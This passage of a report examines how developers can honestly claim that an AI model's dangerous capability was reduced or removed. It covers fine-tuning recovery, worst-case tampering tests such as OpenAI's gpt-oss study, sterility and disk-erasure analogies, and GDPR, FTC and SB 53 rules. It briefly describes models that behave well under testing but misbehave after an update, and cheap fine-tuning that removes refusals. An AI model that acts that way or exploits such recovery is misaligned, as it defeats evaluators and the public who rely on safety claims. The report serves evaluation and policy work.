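*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) reports an extreme case in which models trained for the purpose behave well under testing but misbehave after one harmless-looking update. Its proof implies that testing only a model's answers can't guarantee how the model will behave once someone changes it. The paper doesn't claim that ordinary training produces such models, and it concerns behaviour more than capability.

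Less contrived evidence is mixed, so a developer can't assume either that a reduction will survive an update or that it won't. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026), which examines networks that represent logical formulas, fine-tuning on unrelated clauses restored an erased clause, mainly by reversing the weight changes that had erased it. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), by contrast, a model edited to suppress a secret kept the secret's probability below 0.3% throughout 50 steps of training on background text that never mentioned it. Training on the secret itself restored it within three steps, regardless of which part of the model had been edited.

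The natural remedy is to tie each claim to one exact set of weights and test again when those weights change. In the last stage of Xu and colleagues' unlearning process, the developer repeats the tests after later changes and revises the claim. Cost is a weak reason to skip this step. Casper and colleagues estimate that even a tampering attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and tens of dollars, so a repeat test should be cheap. Training a new reference model can be expensive, but a developer who can't afford one could publish the new scores and state that the comparison is missing.

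A modified copy can inherit the original model's claim if the original's tests covered the modification. If they covered 4-bit compression, for example, a 4-bit copy needs no further test of that change. This matters most for open-weight models, because the developer can't retest the thousands of versions that other people make. The test horizon is the only information the developer can offer about those versions.

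### What published costs tell an attacker

Announcing that $50 of computing restores a dangerous capability shows would-be attackers that the attempt is worth making, and may show them which kind of method to use. This objection has some force for open-weight models, because their developers can't withdraw them once a cheap way to restore the capability becomes known. It has much less force for models on a company's own servers, because outsiders can't fine-tune the weights without the company's permission.

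Secrecy about whether a capability can be recovered would protect the public only if attackers couldn't find out for themselves. When a test costs tens of dollars, anyone able to carry out the recovery can also discover that it works. The people who wouldn't run the test are mostly those who rely on the claim, such as a hospital choosing a model or an official deciding whether a safeguard is adequate. Casper and colleagues argue that managing the risks of open-weight models depends on openness about methods and evaluations as well as weights.

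A developer can still limit what it discloses. The score, the type of treatment and a rough budget are enough for most readers, and the developer can share the training data and settings with outside assessors in confidence. When the developer measures the recovery cost matters more than how much detail it publishes. If it finds before release that recovery costs $50, it can withhold the weights, and the figure is then of little use to an attacker.

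### Whether to keep "permanent"

The FDA's phrase has one advantage, because "permanent" distinguishes a lasting effect from a temporary one. Refusal training also reduces what a model will do for a user, but a jailbreak can undo that within one conversation. A treatment that survives compression and ordinary updates achieves more than refusal training does, and "reduction" alone doesn't convey the difference.

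But readers may well take "permanent reduction" in a claim about AI to mean that the capability is gone. HairFacts believes laser hair-removal customers misread the phrase in the same way. A printed definition can correct the misreading only for people who read it.

"Permanent" is also harder to justify for models than for hair. A hair count that holds steady for a full growth cycle gives some reason to expect the same count a year later, but a reduction that survives 10 GPU-hours of fine-tuning gives no comparable reason to expect that it will survive 100. No model that people can fine-tune without limit, not even a reference model, could satisfy "permanent" in its everyday sense, so a developer who used the word would have to give it a different meaning.

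It would be better to drop the word "permanent". In their position paper on terminology, Yoon and colleagues propose that each term should carry an explicit guarantee and a baseline for judging it, and that researchers should reserve "unlearning" for cases where the treated model matches a retrained one. On the same principle, developers could still use "removal" if they have compared the treated model with a reference model and found no difference, provided they state how closely the two match. Everyone else would write "reduction" and give the recovery result in the same sentence, because headlines and press statements tend to omit the next one. For the invented model, the claim could read, "Treatment cut the score from 70% to 30%, and 100 GPU-hours of fine-tuning brought it back to 66%."

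## Other ways to state the claim and the laws that bear on it

The claim about the invented model consists of two scores and the amount of fine-tuning that moved the model from one to the other. It leaves out who is likely to have 100 GPU-hours of compute and what a model that scores 66% can do. Standards for erasing disks, by contrast, specify how capable an attacker the erasure should withstand, and makers of surgical instruments state the chance that a microbe has survived sterilization. In 2025 OpenAI tested how dangerous experts could make an open-weight model and compared the result with a limit.

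### Naming who could recover it

Deleting a file usually leaves its data on the disk until new data overwrite them. The main US guide to erasing disks properly is *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), or SP 800-88 Revision 2. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in September 2025 to replace a 2014 edition. NIST's notice of the draft defines sanitization as a process that makes access to the data infeasible "for a given level of effort".

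The guide has three levels of sanitization. "Clear" overwrites the storage that a user can reach, which protects against casual retrieval. "Purge" uses stronger methods that should prevent recovery even in a laboratory. "Destroy" means shredding or burning the disk. Cyber Compliance Watch's *NIST SP 800-88*, a summary for businesses, describes the levels this way, but it also says that sanitization makes access infeasible "regardless of the effort applied to recover it". This drops NIST's qualification and makes the claim absolute.

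One way to purge a disk is cryptographic erase, in which everything on the disk is stored encrypted and the operator destroys the key. The encrypted data remain on the disk, so in the terms used for models this is suppression. NIST accepts it because reading the data would require breaking the encryption. A standard based on what people trying to recover the data are able to do can therefore accept suppression if nobody of concern can undo it. Developers have no comparable protection for knowledge in a model's weights, since fine-tuning can restore it without a key.

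Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, offer a list of recoverers that a developer could use in place of NIST's levels. Their framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. It distinguishes four groups:

- ordinary users, who rely on published jailbreaks and ready-made tools
- skilled developers, who can fine-tune a model on a single machine
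- professional teams, who can retrain all of its weights
- well-resourced actors, whose data and computing are comparable to the original developer's

A claim that named the strongest group a treatment had withstood would be easier to understand than a number of GPU-hours, but for open-weight models it could go out of date in a day. Someone who recovers data from a stolen disk in a laboratory gets only the contents of that disk. But as Tse and colleagues point out, a professional team that strips the safeguards from a model can publish the result, and ordinary users can then download it. A claim that ordinary users can't recover a capability therefore holds only until a more capable group recovers it and releases the model. Naming a group is more useful for a model on a company's own servers, because the company decides who can fine-tune it.

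Disks also have agreed erasure procedures. In Revision 2, NIST (2025) replaced nearly all of its own technical instructions with references to an engineering standard, IEEE 2883, to National Security Agency specifications, or to a standard approved by the organisation erasing the disk. A technician who follows one of these can rely on tests that other people did on the same kind of disk. A developer who called a model "purged" would have no such procedure to cite. The word would also suggest that nothing could bring the capability back, just as no laboratory can read data that a disk no longer holds, but a filtered model can still learn what was left out of its training data.

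### Stating a probability

A manufacturer can't see whether a scalpel is sterile, and testing it for microbes would make it unfit for use. So the claim on the packet rests on the sterility assurance level, which is the probability that a living microorganism remains on an item after sterilization. For devices labelled sterile, the FDA generally expects a probability of one in a million or less. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would have to test about three million scalpels and find no living microbes on any of them to confirm this directly.

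Makers instead measure how fast the process kills. At a fixed temperature, steam kills roughly the same fraction of the surviving spores each minute, so the expected number of survivors is

Survivors = N × 10^(−t/D)

where N is the number of spores at the start, t is the exposure time and D is the time it takes to kill 90% of them. Suppose an item starts with a million spores and D is 1.5 minutes. After 9 minutes, one spore is left on average. After 18 minutes the expected number is 0.000001, which at such low values is practically the same as a one-in-a-million chance that any spore is left. The maker counts survivors during the first few minutes, when there are enough to count, and extends the line. The test spores are usually of a harmless kind that is unusually hard to kill.

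The line can be extended because the spores die independently and are all equally hard to kill. If dirt shields some of them, the line bends and the calculation fails, which is why hospitals clean instruments before sterilizing them. Also, nobody tries to revive the spores after the packet is sealed.

Developers know of no such law for unlearning. Suppose ten steps of unlearning cut a model's score above chance by 90%. The developer could not confirm that sixty steps would leave a millionth of it, because after a few dozen steps the score would be indistinguishable from guessing. A model can retain knowledge even when it scores no better than guessing, as Zhang and colleagues' compression tests showed.

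Unlike spores in sterilization, facts don't disappear from a model independently. In Deeb and Roger's tests, retraining a model on some of the removed facts brought back others. The copies of a model aren't independent either. A one-in-a-million risk of contamination means that about one scalpel in a million is contaminated, but every download of a model is identical, so if the lost capability can be restored in one copy, it can be restored in all of them.

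Certified unlearning comes closest to a sterility claim, because it replaces the measured kill rate with a mathematical proof, and a developer could in principle prove a δ of one in a million. But the proofs rarely cover the kind of loss function used to train language models, and they don't limit what a model can learn later. For now, the only probability a developer can honestly state is how often a given kind of recovery attempt succeeds.

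### Setting a ceiling on what remains

In a ceiling test, the developer tries to make the model as dangerous as possible and then judges whether the result is acceptable. The test does not measure how much capability a treatment took away.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b before releasing its weights. The researchers assumed an attacker with expert knowledge and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, who could not afford to build such a model from scratch. They fine-tuned the model to stop refusing, which brought its refusal rate on unsafe requests close to 0%. They then fine-tuned it to do as well as it could in biology and, separately, in hacking.

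The researchers compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with OpenAI's o3, a closed model, and with leading open-weight models. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the High threshold in its risk policy. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's open-weight R1 with web search. In hacking, the fine-tuning made little difference. No model, including o3, could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. According to OpenAI, its safety advisers concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High in biology or hacking.

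A ceiling claim is different from a claim that a capability is gone. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology material out of gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way, and the two got similar biology scores. That result would have given very little support to a claim of reduction. The ceiling claim didn't depend on the cuts working, because it concerned only what the model could do after fine-tuning.

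Whether the result is a ceiling depends on how good the testers are. Strictly, simulated tampering gives a lower bound on what someone could extract from the weights, because an attacker can do at least as well as the testers did and might do better. Tse and colleagues call it an upper bound. OpenAI's use of its own best training methods makes a much better attacker less likely, but Wallace and colleagues list several ways in which they might have fallen short. One is that they did not train gpt-oss on the documents that the filter had removed. This matters particularly for a filtered model, because training on those documents is the obvious thing for an attacker to try.

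Readers also need to know where the threshold is. METR (2025), an independent evaluator, reviewed OpenAI's method under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI adopted nine, and METR considers five of its six most urgent requests met. The sixth asked for clear criteria for the High threshold. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but didn't tell METR what they were. METR also notes that o3 was close to the threshold and had beaten expert scores on three of four biology tests. The public therefore knows that gpt-oss came out below the threshold and that o3 was close to it, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed where it is.

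Another weakness of a ceiling based on other models is that it rises as those models improve. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level.

Developers have since used this approach. In July 2026, Thinking Machines ran a fine-tuning study to bring out the worst-case capabilities of its open-weight Inkling models. From this and other tests, it concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models, though it says that being less dangerous than the most dangerous models is not enough on its own. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues called worst-case tests with hostile fine-tuning a necessary step before releasing weights.

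For a closed model, a milder test without fine-tuning may be enough. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers a version of OpenAI's model without its biological safeguards. Testing this version shows what a successful jailbreak could expose but not what fine-tuning could add, which matters less while outsiders don't have the weights.

### One filtered model, four claims

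Suppose a developer filters hazardous biology out of a model's training data. The model scores 28% on a four-option multiple-choice test, and an otherwise identical unfiltered model scores 70%. Fine-tuning on the missing subject raises the filtered model's score to 42% after 10 GPU-hours and 61% after 100. The table shows how to word a claim about this invented model under each standard.

| Standard | Claim |
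|---|---|
| Percentage reduction | Filtering lowered the score above chance by 93%. Fine-tuning restored 33% of the loss after 10 GPU-hours and 79% after 100. |
| Recoverer's means | Ordinary users' methods did not raise the score above 30%. A skilled developer with one machine reached 42%, and a professional team reached 61%. Nobody tested what a well-resourced actor could do. |
| Probability | Thirty teams worked independently with 10 GPU-hours each, and none reached 50%. With 95% confidence, fewer than one such team in ten would succeed. |
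| Ceiling | After the strongest fine-tuning tried, the model scored 61%. The developer had set a limit of 65% in advance. The best existing open-weight model scores 63% after the same fine-tuning. |

The percentage claim is the only one that shows whether the filter did anything. The means claim shows whom to worry about, which is useful to a company that controls who can fine-tune the model. The probability claim sounds the most rigorous but is the least informative here, because it covers only teams that stop at 10 GPU-hours, and a team with 100 reached 61%.

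Someone deciding whether to publish the weights would learn most from the ceiling claim, since it compares the model with a limit and with what people can already download. But a developer with a weak model could make the same claim without having filtered anything. The claim also depends entirely on whether 65% is a sensible limit, and no one has established what score on a proxy benchmark makes a model dangerous. The ceiling and percentage claims need the same fine-tuning runs, so a developer who has done them for one claim can use them for both. The ceiling claim also requires testing the rival model and justifying the limit.

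### Where the law requires erasure

Privacy law may require a developer to erase personal data, and a large reduction may not meet that requirement. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, gives people the right to have their personal data erased on certain grounds, for example if a company processed the data unlawfully or if the person withdraws the consent the company relied on. The right has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression.

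The GDPR doesn't define erasure. In 2018, Austria's data protection authority accepted anonymisation as a way to erase data, and held that the anonymisation did not have to be irreversible by every future technology. When a model counts as anonymous therefore matters. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, addressed this question in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) after a request from Ireland's authority.

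The EDPB holds that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights even if nobody designed the model to reveal them. It considers a model anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting training data about a person from the model and the likelihood of obtaining such data by querying it, intentionally or not, are both "insignificant". This assessment must take into account "all the means reasonably likely to be used". Those means depend on cost, time and available technology, so a model that passes today could fail after someone finds a cheaper method.

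The EDPB's standard for anonymity is less strict than removal in the technical sense, since a model can pass without matching a reference model, but much stricter than a high percentage reduction. The likelihood of extracting personal data has to be insignificant for every person whose data the developer used, so a developer can't offset one person's exposed medical record with good results for everyone else. The EDPB also says that authorities may expect different levels of testing for a public model, which unknown people can attack in unknown ways, than for one that only employees can reach. An open-weight model that reveals someone's address again after routine 4-bit compression would be hard to defend as anonymous.

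The EDPB mentions unlearning only among measures that go beyond a developer's legal obligations. These include "post-training techniques that attempt to remove or suppress personal data", where "attempt" seems well chosen. If a developer has trained a model unlawfully, an authority can impose a fine or order the developer to erase part of the dataset. Where that isn't possible, it can order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, if doing so is proportionate. In judging proportionality, the authority may consider whether the developer could fix the problem another way. The EDPB's example is retraining, which would also meet the technical definition of removal if the developer left the data out.

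US regulators have also ordered companies to delete models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete facial recognition models it had developed with its users' photos. Deleting a model avoids any argument about what its weights still contain, but it helps little once other people have copies.

A developer has a strong reason to claim that a model is anonymous. According to the EDPB, if a company trains a model unlawfully and then anonymises it, the GDPR doesn't apply to running the model, and the unlawful training should not affect that later use. An overstated claim of unlearning could therefore let a developer avoid obligations that should still apply.

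The GDPR protects information about people, so it creates no duty to erase a dangerous capability. A developer that has erased every patient's name from a model may leave the model's knowledge of virology untouched.

### Where the law punishes overstatement

For dangerous capabilities, the more relevant laws concern what a developer says. The FTC enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. Under its 1984 policy statement on advertising, a company must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. If a company advertises that tests prove something, it must have that kind of evidence. How much evidence is reasonable depends partly on the consequences if the claim is false, the cost of getting the evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field would expect.

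By those criteria, "permanently removed" is hard to support. An error could have serious consequences, a basic recovery test costs tens of dollars, and experts in unlearning would expect one.

The FTC has applied this approach to AI. In December 2024 it brought a case against IntelliVision, a maker of facial recognition software, alleging that the company lacked evidence for its claim that the software was free of gender and racial bias. An unlearning company that says it has removed a model's bias makes a similar claim and would need tests to support it.

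A claim can also be deceptive even if every sentence in it is true, because the FTC considers what reasonable customers take an advertisement to mean. "Reduced by 93%" is accurate for the invented filtered model, but an advertisement that left out the 79% recovery could still mislead. Defining "permanent" in small print would not necessarily protect a company that used the word.

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI models, took effect in January 2026. One of its sections, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, forbids a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models or about how it manages that risk. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries,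 or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, for example by giving expert-level help with a biological or chemical weapon.

A public statement that a frontier model can no longer help anyone make a biological weapon would probably fall under this law. A statement that the model's score on a biology quiz fell from 70% to 28% is less clearly about catastrophic risk and easier to defend. The law therefore gives developers some reason to report measurements.

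The law exempts a statement that the developer made in good faith and that "was reasonable under the circumstances". That should protect a developer whose careful recovery tests missed a method that someone found later. It is less likely to protect a developer that ran no recovery tests, because researchers have recovered capabilities after unlearning in so many published studies that skipping the tests is hard to call reasonable. However, it is uncertain how a court would apply the exemption.

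California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025). Legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The law defines a large frontier developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million. The penalty is modest for such a company, since one maximum penalty would be less than 0.2% of its yearly revenue. SB 53 covers only developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing. A small company that sells unlearning as a service would usually fall outside it, though the FTC's rules would still apply to its US advertising.

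### No official meaning for "unlearned"

The FDA can control the word "permanent" on a laser's label because makers need its clearance before they sell the device. No public body appears to have defined "unlearned" or "removed" for AI models in a comparable way, or to approve such wording before a model is released. NIST's definition of sanitization applies to storage media. The EDPB refers to unlearning techniques without specifying what a technique must achieve to count as unlearning.

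If a regulator challenged a developer's claim to have removed a capability, the two sides would first have to argue about what "removed" means. The developer could say it meant that the model scores near chance in ordinary use, and the regulator could reply that customers took it to mean that nobody could bring the capability back.
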